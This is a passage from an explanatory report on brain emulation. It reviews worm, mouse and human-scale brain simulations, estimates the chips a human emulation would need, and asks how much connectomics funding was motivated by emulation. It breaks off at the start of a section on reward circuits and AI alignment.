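Others had tried to simulate the worm before OpenWorm. In 2004, a team at Hiroshima University presented a model that responded to a virtual poke on the head but did little else. The team didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. At MIT, David Dalrymple planned to get better data by stimulating neurons in living worms with light. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, he said in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

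OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration, started in 2011 to build "the world's first virtual organism", a whole worm whose behaviour would emerge from simulated cells. According to its roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026), the simulation so far has 302 neurons, identical except for their connections. They drive 95 muscles in a soft body made of about 100,000 particles, and the body bends in waves. Signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot sense anything.

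OpenWorm reports that its simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of real worms'. But its roadmap also lists the tool for automatically checking this as broken, and describes the standard run as 15 milliseconds long. At the normal speed Randi and colleagues give, a real worm would crawl about 2 micrometres in that time, or 0.2% of its length. A run that short can't show a full crawling wave, so the comparison is very weak evidence unless it used longer runs.

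OpenWorm's most useful products are probably its tools. Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026), in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, ran its neural model on a single chip designed for brain-like computing, 514 to 1,211 times faster than with the usual software. This speedup lets researchers run more experiments with the model in the same time, but it doesn't make the model a more accurate simulation of the worm.

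### BAAIWorm and its closed loop

The most complete worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapses and body, and adds feedback from the environment to the neurons, which OpenWorm lacked.

The model divides each neuron into many compartments, all less than 2 micrometres long, and includes 14 types of ion channel. The team checked its models of five neurons against electrode recordings and chose values for the others according to their function. It then adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in calcium recordings from real worms. The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the team fitted the model to these correlations, the match is not an independent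 test.

The simulated worm's body has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes how the concentration of food around the worm affects its neurons, which contract its muscles and move it to a place with a different concentration. The worm zigzags towards the food. When the team removed the synapses, the electrical junctions or the neurons' branches, the worm had trouble moving forwards.

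The center describes the model as covering all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136, or 45%, which is half of what their definition of a whole brain requires. The model reproduces only crawling towards food, while real worms also lay eggs, sleep and learn to avoid smells they associate with harm. The worm connectome that controlled a fly's body also shows that lifelike movement can be weak evidence that the underlying brain model is accurate.

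### Stimulating one neuron at a time

To find out how signals travel through the worm, Randi and colleagues activated single neurons with light and used calcium imaging to record how other neurons in the head responded. The light normally used for calcium imaging also activates many of the proteins that researchers use to switch neurons on, so the experiment needed a new strain of worm whose protein responds to purple light instead.

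The team used 113 worms, held still but awake, and stimulated a new neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm. Together, the recordings cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The test was strict, so the true number is probably higher. The effects can pass through other neurons, so a pair that passed the test may not have a synapse between them.

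The team then compared the results with a simulation based on the connectome. The simulation used synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger responses. But across all pairs, its predictions of response size were worse than guessing the average (an *R*² below zero). Many neurons with a synapse between them showed no effect on each other, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one.

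Some of these unexpected responses came from neuropeptides, which can reach other cells without a synapse. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded to it. In mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, the three types of neuron that the team examined closely responded more weakly or not at all. The team searched for similar cases and found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate entirely outside synapses, about as quickly as other pairs.

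Measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. But the experiment used a special strain that is much less active than normal worms, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. The simulation also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond, and these, rather than the connectome, may explain some of the mismatch.

### Which explanations for the slow progress hold up?

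**Unknown signs and strengths.** A worm neuron can send both excitatory and inhibitory signals to the same partner, so the genes it expresses may not show which effect dominates. The neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but excites it through a neuropeptide. Randi and colleagues fitted the sign and strength of every connection to their measurements. The predictions improved but were still poor, so unknown signs and strengths explain only part of the problem.

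The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them, but no simulation includes them, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Randi and colleagues' results show that this is a serious omission. However, the connectome still predicted signals poorly in mutants with impaired neuropeptide signalling, so adding neuropeptides to a simulation would probably not be enough.

Most worm neurons send **graded signals** instead of firing spikes. Their voltage rises and falls smoothly, and the signal they pass on gets stronger or weaker with it. This makes it harder to reuse methods from other animals, but it seems the weakest explanation for why the worm hasn't been emulated, because OpenWorm already models graded signals. Graded signals may even help, since researchers don't have to record fast enough to catch every spike.

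A better explanation is that modellers lacked the data to choose between possible models. Electrodes can record from only about three worm neurons at once, and many combinations of neuron properties can produce the same behaviour. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) says of OpenWorm that "Data was the limiting factor all along." More money in the 1990s could hardly have produced an emulation, because the tools for collecting the data came later. Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and the calcium sensors and fast microscopes needed to record the whole brain only became good enough in the 2010s.

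Lack of money better explains why the worm has not been emulated in the years since then. OpenWorm's roadmap estimates that the first phase of repairs and data work would take about 133 hours, just over three weeks for one full-time person, yet none of the phase's five parts had a named leader. Worm research is also spread across many laboratories, none of which has all the necessary skills. In 2021, Stephen Larson, who long led OpenWorm, called for a dedicated institute to bring these laboratories together.

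### Would a larger animal be easier?

The smallest nervous system may not be the easiest to model. The worm has so few neurons that each one seems to do several jobs, and different parts of a single neuron can process separate signals. Neuropeptides can also drift across much of the worm's nervous system, and Randi and colleagues suggest that their effects may be slower, weaker or more local in larger brains. Shiu and colleagues' very simple simulation of the fly seems to support this argument, since most of its tested predictions were right.

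But the fly simulation had an easier test, because it mostly had to predict whether a neuron responds or affects a behaviour. The worm simulation had to predict the *size* of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons, and it too did better on the less precise test of which pairs respond more strongly. Neuropeptides also caused at least one of the fly simulation's failures.

The best reply to the argument is that researchers can find out what a model of the worm is missing. They can identify every neuron in every worm, so they can combine results from thousands of animals. A single neuron in a mouse's cortex receives thousands of inputs, roughly as many as the worm's entire nervous system has connections, and nobody can record them all. Haspel and colleagues also judged that stimulating every cell type in a fly while recording its whole brain was not yet feasible. A complete model of a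 worm would therefore be much easier to check than a complete model of a fly, even though a rough model of a fly may be easier to build than a rough model of a worm.

### The proposal to perturb every neuron

Haspel and 36 other researchers propose to measure each neuron's input-output function, the rule by which its inputs and the worm's internal state determine its activity. Passive recordings aren't enough, since two neurons may be active together only because a third drives both. In a test with 100 simulated neurons, stimulating some of them improved predictions much more than recording for longer did.

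In one version of the plan, a machine would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope. Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of carrying a light-sensitive switch, so a flash of light would activate about two random neurons per worm. One set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year, which Haspel and colleagues consider enough to measure the effects of stimulating all roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. However, both neurons in a given pair would carry the switch in only about two worms a year. That seems like too little data, because Randi and colleagues found that responses often varied between trials and animals, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition.

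The total work required is also uncertain. Haspel and colleagues calculate that they need about 900,000 seconds of recording, or 250 hours (they mistakenly write 250 days), but elsewhere they expect many thousands of hours of experiments. By late 2025, they had not published a budget.

They define success more clearly. The model would have to crawl, turn, feed, defecate and lay eggs in a simulated body, and a model of a male would also have to mate. The model would also have to predict the effect of stimulating any neuron. Because real worms vary, the test would compare groups. A thousand simulated worms, each with slightly different parameter values, should respond to any stimulation as a thousand real worms do, with the same range of behaviour.

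Even this would not copy a particular worm, because the values would come from many animals. It would not have to learn either, because Haspel and colleagues exclude behaviour that takes longer than a recording of a few minutes.

The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposes stimulating and recording each worm's neurons, then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same worm. Haspel and colleagues hope this data will help researchers infer what neurons do from their structure in larger brains too.

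## What did the large simulations of mammalian brains achieve?

Two European projects on mammalian brains had far more money than the worm modellers, who could blame some of their slow progress on a lack of funding. The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project followed in 2013, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. Neither produced a simulated human brain, the goal that had made them famous. Since then, other teams have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but software generated nearly all the individual connections at random.

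### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, started Blue Brain with a supercomputer from IBM. His first target was a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and he planned to work up to a whole brain. In 2009, he told an audience in Oxford that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years.

The project's main result, from 2015, was a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. It had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The neurons' shapes and electrical behaviour came from measurements of real cells, but nobody had a wiring diagram of the tissue. Markram's team therefore packed the shapes into a virtual block, found where their branches came close enough to touch, and deleted contacts until the numbers matched laboratory measurements for some types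 of connection. The simulated tissue then reproduced the results of several experiments without further adjustment.

*Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a much larger successor, with 4.2 million neurons (about 2% of those in a rat's brain) and 13.2 billion synapses. This model also reproduced laboratory experiments, and researchers have used it to study topics including plasticity and the sources of the brain's electrical signals. One reviewer wrote that its limitations "mostly remain" but called it a step forward and a useful resource. The reviewer also quoted the paper's statement that other researchers can use this model, unlike the 2015 one.

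Markram also led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which promised a simulation of the whole human brain and eventually involved more than a hundred institutions. In 2014, its leaders removed a group working on cognition from the core project. That July, more than 150 neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred others later added their names. They called the project too narrow and badly governed, and threatened to boycott it. Many of them also thought neuroscientists knew far too little about the brain to learn much from a simulation built from the bottom up. In 2015, a mediation panel largely agreed with the complaints. The project replaced its leadership and put more effort into shared tools and data.

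Markram and his allies replied that the critics had misunderstood the project, which they described as an effort to build computing tools for neuroscience. They argued that thousands of laboratories were publishing results that nobody put together. Building a simulation would force researchers to combine these results and would show which measurements were missing, so they thought it made sense to start before the data were complete.

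By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed atlases of the human brain, simulation software, computers with brain-inspired chips, and EBRAINS, an online platform through which researchers share data and tools. Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, and says several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". This wording understates the shortfall, since Blue Brain did not simulate a human brain. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that one of its programs, BluePyOpt, made it easier to fit model neurons to recordings automatically. Similar methods later produced large libraries of neuron models.

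### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. It ran on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations* calls it a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex".

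The neurons are the best-measured part of the simulation. Neulite, the program that ran it, uses neuron models from an Allen Institute database. The institute fitted these models to electrical recordings and traced shapes of individual mouse cells. Each model neuron has hundreds of compartments, but in models of this type only the area around the cell body has active ion channels, although real dendrites have them too.

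The wiring is much less certain. It is based on the institute's Connectivity Atlas, which maps how strongly each region sends fibres to the others but not which neuron connects to which. The largest synapse-level map of mouse cortex covers only about a cubic millimetre, so modellers have to generate the exact connections for nearly all of the 26 billion synapses by rule instead of copying them from a real brain.

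The simulated cortex was at rest, and neither team's announcement includes a comparison with recordings from a mouse. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute team, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He presented the run as a test of technical feasibility and warned that a model can run at this scale and still be incomplete or wrong.

The simulation succeeded as a test of feasibility. One second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, whereas simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time. Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a macaque's brain, which has 6 billion neurons, could fit on the same machine. His Japanese counterpart, Tadashi Yamazaki, calls the work "only the first step" in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

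### Eighty-six billion neurons

The best-known simulation at human scale comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. It modeled 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du et al., 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*).

The model's large-scale layout came from MRI scans of one author's brain, divided into about 24,000 small blocks. The amount of grey matter in each block determined its number of neurons, and a kind of MRI that follows nerve fibres gave the probability of connections between blocks. This kind of scan can't show which direction a fibre carries signals.

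The finer details were almost all assumed or random. A typical block of cortex contained about 830,000 neurons, and software chose their connections at random, following general rules about the layers of the cortex. Each neuron in the cortex received an average of 1,000 inputs, though Lu and colleagues note that the real number can be as high as 10,000. Neurons in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, received an average of 100. (These averages imply about 24 trillion synapses, half the 47.8 trillion the team reports, so the two figures probably count synapses differently.) The model also left out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons.

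About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons were in the cerebellum, which has 80% of the brain's neurons but only 10% of its mass. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* argues that simulating a human-scale cerebellum would therefore accomplish 80% of a human-scale brain simulation. That's true by number of neurons, but it shows that the number is a poor measure of how much of a brain has been simulated. The simulation in that earlier paper ran 578 times slower than real time. During a reflexive eye movement, one type of simulated cell fired 50 to 80 times a second, which is within the 20 to 100 that researchers have measured in various animals, though a range that wide is easy to match.

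The Fudan simulation's speed depended on how often its neurons fired. It ran 65 times slower than real time at about 7 spikes a second per neuron, and 119 times slower at 30. The often-quoted figure of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest of the three settings that Lu and colleagues tested.

The researchers compared the model with a person rather than an animal. First, they adjusted the strength of its synapses until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched the author's resting fMRI scans, with an average correlation of 0.93. Because they had tuned the model to those signals, the match shows only that the model was flexible enough to fit them.

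In a second, harder test, one of the authors lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team worked out from the scans what input his visual cortex must have received, fed this into the model, and left the other regions as they were at rest. The model's activity had an average correlation of 0.53 with his real brain activity, falling to 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual input matched better, so the coarse wiring from MRI probably contributed to the match. The model's activity also predicted his ratings with a correlation of 0.575, which accounts for about a third of their variation. But the model's input came from his own brain's response to each picture rather than from the picture itself, and that response may already have contained much of the information about his rating.

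In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also based the layout on MRI, and drew the synapses' strengths and delays from bell curves. The model can't learn. They show a few thousand neurons firing in a normal and an epileptic version of the model, but don't compare either with recordings of real neurons. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between such simulations and fMRI, though they call it a promising direction for research.

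### Why the processors mostly wait

These simulations use very little of their computers' arithmetic power. Feng and colleagues report that the Fugaku simulation sustained about 7 quadrillion operations a second, less than 2% of what the machine can do. Their own simulation sustained 24 quadrillion, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used.

This is because updating a synapse takes only a few operations, but the processor must first fetch the synapse's state from memory. A neuron's spike can affect thousands of cells whose data are scattered across memory, so fetching takes longer than calculating. Chip makers have also improved arithmetic much faster than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold.

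Communication between chips causes similar delays. A spike is a tiny message that may have to reach thousands of processors. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links typically reach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity. The team's software bundles messages going the same way. Because a spike takes time to travel down an axon, the software can also send its message before it is due, while the processors do other work. The simulation ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

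Feng and colleagues also developed a way to save memory by not storing synapses. The program keeps a short procedure for generating random numbers and uses it to recreate a neuron's synapses whenever that neuron fires, much as the 100-billion-neuron simulation did in 2005. In a smaller test, this cut memory use to 22%. The method only works because the synapses are random and never change. A person's connections can't be generated by a short procedure, and a brain that learns has to store what has changed, so an emulation would lose most of this saving.

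### How many chips would one human emulation need?

Nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, and Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a useful middle case. Each neuron has five compartments with ion channels, each synapse can briefly strengthen or weaken, and the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second.

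A neuron in this model takes about 345 operations per step, and a synapse about 8. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the arithmetic for real time is:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The synapses account for 98% of the total. At 16 bytes each, their state takes up 2.7 petabytes, and a program that updates every synapse at every step must read all of it 10,000 times a second.

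Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, reads about 3 terabytes a second and performs about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. (Its much faster circuits for AI don't suit this kind of calculation.) The middle column of the table shows each requirement divided by one chip's capacity. The last column is for an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It assumes that each neuron spikes once a second and that each arriving spike requires about 100 operations and 64 bytes of memory traffic.

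| Limit | H100s if every synapse updates at every step | H100s if synapses update only on spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 210,000 | 5,000 |
| Memory size | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Memory speed | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

The range in the last cell assumes that reading from scattered locations reaches only 10% to 30% of the memory's full speed. The event-driven program needs seven times as much memory as there would be on the chips required for its arithmetic. Providing that memory would take about 34,000 H100s, or fewer than 10,000 of Nvidia's newer chips with 288 gigabytes each, if they are fast enough. This agrees with the Allen Institute's estimate that a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre.

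Simulating long-term learning would take more H100s, about 68,000 if it doubled the state of each synapse. Storing some numbers less precisely could bring that down to about 40,000. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce it to 10,000 or 20,000, but nobody has tested whether a brain model would behave the same way without them.

The calculation also depends on how often neurons fire. At 7 spikes a second, the lowest rate in the Fudan simulation, memory traffic would be seven times higher and would again be the main limit, so at least 85,000 chips would be needed. Simulating neurons in more detail would take far more computing power. If the computing power needed rises in proportion to the number of neurons, running the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex in real time at the Fugaku model's level of detail would take more than 50,000 computers like Fugaku.

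All these figures could be too low because of the time chips need to communicate with each other. For the simulation to run in real time, every chip has to finish its calculations and exchange spikes within 0.1 milliseconds. Lu and colleagues' simulation, which used simpler neurons and older chips, needed at least 65 milliseconds for each step.

### What does size show?

The large simulations show that software can coordinate a network with as many neurons as a human brain, though much more slowly than real time. In 2005, there was serious doubt that this could be done. Coordinating a network of that size is now a smaller problem for emulation than getting the data to put into it.

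The large simulations show almost nothing about whether such a network works like a brain, and the Fudan model is the clearest evidence of this. Lu and colleagues fitted it to the scans using a version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and report that much larger versions gave highly consistent fMRI signals. If a network 430 times smaller passes the same test, the test can't show that the other 85.8 billion neurons behave correctly. Each fMRI measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which means many different networks could produce the same measurement.

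A far smaller model allows a better test. The Allen Institute's model of part of the mouse's visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons, and some of its connection strengths were also fitted to recordings. But *Brain Modeling ToolKit* explains that researchers can use any film as input, because 17,400 simulated channels, based on recordings from the thalamus, convert it into spikes. Researchers can then compare the activity of the model's neurons with electrode recordings from awake mice that watched the same film. This would reveal wrong predictions at the level of single cells and spikes, a test that no human-scale simulation has yet undergone.

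## How much of this work was done for the sake of emulation?

Very little of this work was done for the sake of emulation. Neuroscience funders paid for most of the fly maps, and a US intelligence agency paid for the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The groups that name emulation as their goal have so far worked mainly with data and models that other people made. Some of those people also hope for emulation, though, and several now work with these groups.

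Stated aims are imperfect evidence of motive, because people write grant applications and founding documents for their readers and may leave out a private hope or play up a fashionable one. The funders' aims are better evidence, because if they were paying for ordinary neuroscience, the project could probably have gone ahead without anyone hoping for emulation.

### The groups that want to emulate brains

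Eon Systems, which made the embodied fly, is the clearest case of work done for the sake of emulation. Its stated mission is "emulating human-scale intelligence", and The Decoder reported that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. A page titled *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* links this goal to advanced AI.

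Untapped Ventures, one of Eon's investors, reports a seed round of $3.5 million led by Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised data storage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost far more, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Untapped seems to have overestimated the field's progress. Its announcement mentions the "recent completion of a mouse brain map" with about 75 million neurons, but the project it describes had mapped only about 0.2% of a mouse's brain.

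The Carboncopies Foundation is a nonprofit that exists to promote emulation. It runs workshops, is writing an ethics framework and is preparing a "Brain Emulation Challenge". For the challenge, software generates artificial brains whose workings are fully known, and researchers test whether their methods can recover those workings. The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) also describes a prize that the foundation runs with the Brain Preservation Foundation. In November 2025, four papers won $25,000 each, and the first team to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses will win $100,000. Emulation from preserved tissue depends on being able to do this.

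The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* was also written for the sake of emulation, although one of its five authors, Anton Arkhipov, works at the Allen Institute. Zanichelli and colleagues recall that Schons and Isaak Freeman set out in 2024 to write an article about emulation but found that they lacked the basis for half their claims. Fieldcrest, the Foresight Institute and Schons's own company supported the resulting report. It is meant to attract people to the field, and collects other researchers' results instead of presenting new experiments.

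### How many people work on emulation?

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They think the total would probably still be under 5,000 if it included people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

Both numbers are the authors' own judgement. They offer no survey or definition of who counts, and warn that it is "hard to pinpoint numbers". The project's web page omits this warning and states the figure of 500 as fact.

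The total depends heavily on who counts as working on emulation. Carboncopies alone reports nearly 100 team members, which would be about a fifth of the total, but they include writers, educators and philosophers. Eon Systems credits five people with its embodied fly. If only people with full-time technical jobs in emulation counted, the total would presumably be well below 500.

### E11 Bio and Convergent Research

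It is harder to tell how far emulation motivates E11 Bio, which develops the barcoding method PRISM. E11 Bio is one of the "focused research organisations" set up by the nonprofit Convergent Research. These are temporary, nonprofit start-ups that build a tool or dataset for other scientists to use.

Payne, who co-founded E11, writes that mapping whole brains could lead to more human-like AI, treatments for brain disorders and "even simulating our own brain circuitry". He has a personal reason to care about the treatments, since two of his grandparents died of neurodegenerative diseases during his PhD, according to Balwit. He also gave a talk, "Connectomics & AI Safety", at a 2024 workshop on whole-brain emulation, and Foresight Institute's page *Andrew Payne* lists the recording.

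Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists brain simulation and AI safety among the uses of E11's maps, after medical uses, while its *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* mentions only neuroscience and human health. Both pages name Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Hearst Foundations, James Fickel and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation as donors. Neither page gives the amounts donated or the donors' reasons, so any of these aims could have persuaded them.

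An interest in AI safety also doesn't have to involve emulation. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Convergent co-founder Adam Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five small mammals. They hope that maps of reward circuits will help people design safer AI. They also cite benefits to medicine and energy-efficient computing, but don't mention emulation. E11 therefore belongs in a mixed group, whose members have emulation or AI safety among their aims but could justify most of their work without either.

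### Neuroscience, medicine and machine intelligence

Mala Murthy's and Sebastian Seung's laboratories at Princeton created FlyWire with funding from the US BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme for brain research. According to FlyWire, Wellcome funded their partners in Cambridge. The BRAIN Initiative also funds mapping tools more broadly. NINDS's *NIH BRAIN Initiative launches projects* lists work on cheaper electron microscopy, barcoded viruses and maps of marmoset brains.

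Seung's own motives are more complicated. The profile *Sebastian Seung's Quest to Map the Human Brain* describes him as an increasingly depressed theorist who spent his days arguing about how the brain might work, with no way to scan one for the answers. That gave him a scientific reason to want a wiring diagram, but he was also interested in uploading, which he discussed at length in his 2012 book *Connectome*. FlyWire still belongs with ordinary neuroscience because its funders were paying for a research resource, and fly biologists quickly began using it as one.

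Janelia, which the Howard Hughes Medical Institute runs, began its project to map the fly brain in 2006. Davi Bock's laboratory there took the images that FlyWire used. Bock has since moved to the University of Vermont, where he leads a $19 million effort to make large-scale electron microscopy available to more biologists. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) says he chose this over finding another "Mount Everest" connectome to map. Someone whose main goal was emulation would probably have chosen to map a bigger brain.

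The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, committed $100 million to MICrONS, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*. Of this, $18.7 million went to the Allen Institute (2016). IARPA's *MICrONS* describes the program's purpose as closing the gap between human analysts and automated pattern recognition by "reverse-engineering the algorithms of the brain".

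IARPA wanted to understand how cortex computes, so that programmers could use the same methods in software that doesn't copy a brain. This is close to the opposite of emulation, in which Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Jeff Lichtman, the team's long-standing partner at Harvard, write that they hope to make basic discoveries and find "fingerprints" of neurological and psychiatric diseases in the brain's wiring. Members of the team have spoken at events about emulation, but this is weak evidence that emulation motivates their work.

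Flourish, a newer company with much more money, also belongs in this group. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that it raised $500 million to study real neurons and their connections. The company wants to find the brain's "core algorithm" and build AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts, about as much power as a laptop. It has not yet shown a working system. Flourish plans to borrow the brain's efficiency, which doesn't require copying any particular brain, though Tech Times says the company wants to "emulate brain function".

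| Project | Money | Main purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems | $3.5 million seed round | Emulating a mouse brain, then a human one |
| Bock's microscopy project | $19 million | Giving more biologists access to electron microscopy |
| MICrONS | $100 million | Better machine learning |
| NIH's 2023 mapping programme | $150 million | Methods for mapping whole brains |
| Marblestone and Payne's proposal | $150 million requested | Safer AI and medicine |
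| Flourish | $500 million | AI that uses less power |

This table doesn't count the Human Brain Project as emulation because the project promised a general model of the human brain, built from many sources of data, rather than a copy of one person's brain. With about €600 million in funding, it would otherwise top the table.

### People and tools that crossed over

Philip Shiu is the best example of someone who moved between these groups. His simulation of the fly brain appeared in *Nature* in 2024 as academic neuroscience. In February 2025, he presented it at a Carboncopies workshop on emulation, alongside Janne Lappalainen, who had built the fly vision model. Shiu then co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon, and helped make Eon's embodied fly. He therefore links all three of the main emulation efforts, which would be less surprising if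 the field is tiny.

Others work on both sides without changing jobs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) argues that neuroscience can help make AI safe. Its authors include Arkhipov, Marblestone, Payne and Andreas Tolias, who led one of the MICrONS teams. Three of them, including Zanichelli, were at the Amaranth Foundation, whose founder, James Fickel, also funds E11. At least one donor therefore supports both the mapping technology and research into its use for AI safety.

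The November 2025 prize event had a panel with Michał Januszewski from Google, Sven Dorkenwald from the Allen Institute and Payne from E11. Carboncopies reports that far more people came than the 115 the room could hold. Seung has started a company, Memazing, which Carboncopies describes as working on problems close to emulation. Muir's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article published by the Allen Institute, says scientists now consider emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if". That claim is too sweeping, but emulation has clearly become more respectable.

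Software and data have mostly passed from ordinary neuroscience to emulation. Eon's brain, vision and body models all came from academic laboratories. E11's software for tracing neurons builds on a method that Arlo Sheridan developed with researchers at Janelia before he joined E11's team. Payne also wants to adapt Google's image viewer and the proofreading system that FlyWire and MICrONS used. Emulation work may contribute more to ordinary neuroscience in future, because E11 shares its methods openly with other laboratories.

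### Did emulation hopes drive the fly connectome?

The funding record doesn't suggest that the fly brain was mapped for the sake of emulation. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, NIH and Wellcome had ordinary scientific reasons to pay for the map, and fly biologists wanted it badly enough to do much of the proofreading themselves. The dates are weaker evidence. Janelia started mapping the fly two years before Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap for whole-brain emulation, and fifteen years before Convergent established E11, but the idea of uploading is much older than the roadmap.

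Hopes for emulation did help produce some important maps. The best example is the work of Kenneth Hayworth, who leads the Brain Preservation Foundation and openly hopes for mind uploading. In Lichtman's laboratory, he helped invent a machine that collects thin slices of brain on tape, and the team that mapped the fragment of human cortex used this kind of machine. At Janelia, he developed a heated knife that cuts tissue into thick slabs with almost no loss. The hemibrain team used it to divide the brain into pieces that several microscopes could image. FlyWire's images didn't depend on either tool.

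Smaller contributions include E11's barcodes. Zanichelli and colleagues compiled and published 24 datasets on the state of the field, along with a cost calculator. Eon's announcement also led to calls for agreed tests. But no organisation founded for emulation has yet produced a wiring diagram of a whole brain.

### What would show that a result depended on emulation hopes?

Hayworth wanted uploading, but his motive may not have affected the result. Lichtman's laboratory wanted connectomes anyway, and other groups were automating electron microscopy in different ways. Hayworth's tools may have brought the maps forward by a few years, or someone else might have built something similar at about the same time.

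To show that a result depended on hopes for emulation, one would need evidence that it would not have happened without them. It would help to know that ordinary funders had rejected the project and that a donor then paid for it *because* of emulation. Letters or internal memos from the time would be better evidence than interviews given after the project succeeded. One would also have to check whether anyone else was close to the same result. If another laboratory reached it independently within a year, hopes for emulation could have sped it up by at most a year.

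Expansion microscopy would probably have been used to trace neurons without PRISM, because the academic team behind LICONN released a preprint in March 2024, nine months before Payne announced PRISM. Researchers at Harvard had also used random combinations of colours to tell neurons apart in 2007. E11 added a much larger set of protein barcodes, combined with expansion microscopy and software that uses both. Convergent could help show whether these additions depended on the larger goal by publishing E11's early funding applications, including any that failed, and its donors' reasons for giving.

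## Could maps of innate drives and reward circuits help align brain-like AI?

Circuits below the cortex make an animal hungry, frightened or attached to its young, and signal reward when it meets a need. Marblestone and Payne's request to Congress rests on the idea that understanding these circuits, even without emulating a brain, might help developers give AI better motives. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has developed this idea in the most detail. His argument applies only if somebody builds brain-like AI, meaning AI that learns from built-in reward signals using algorithms like the brain's.

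### A learner and its teacher

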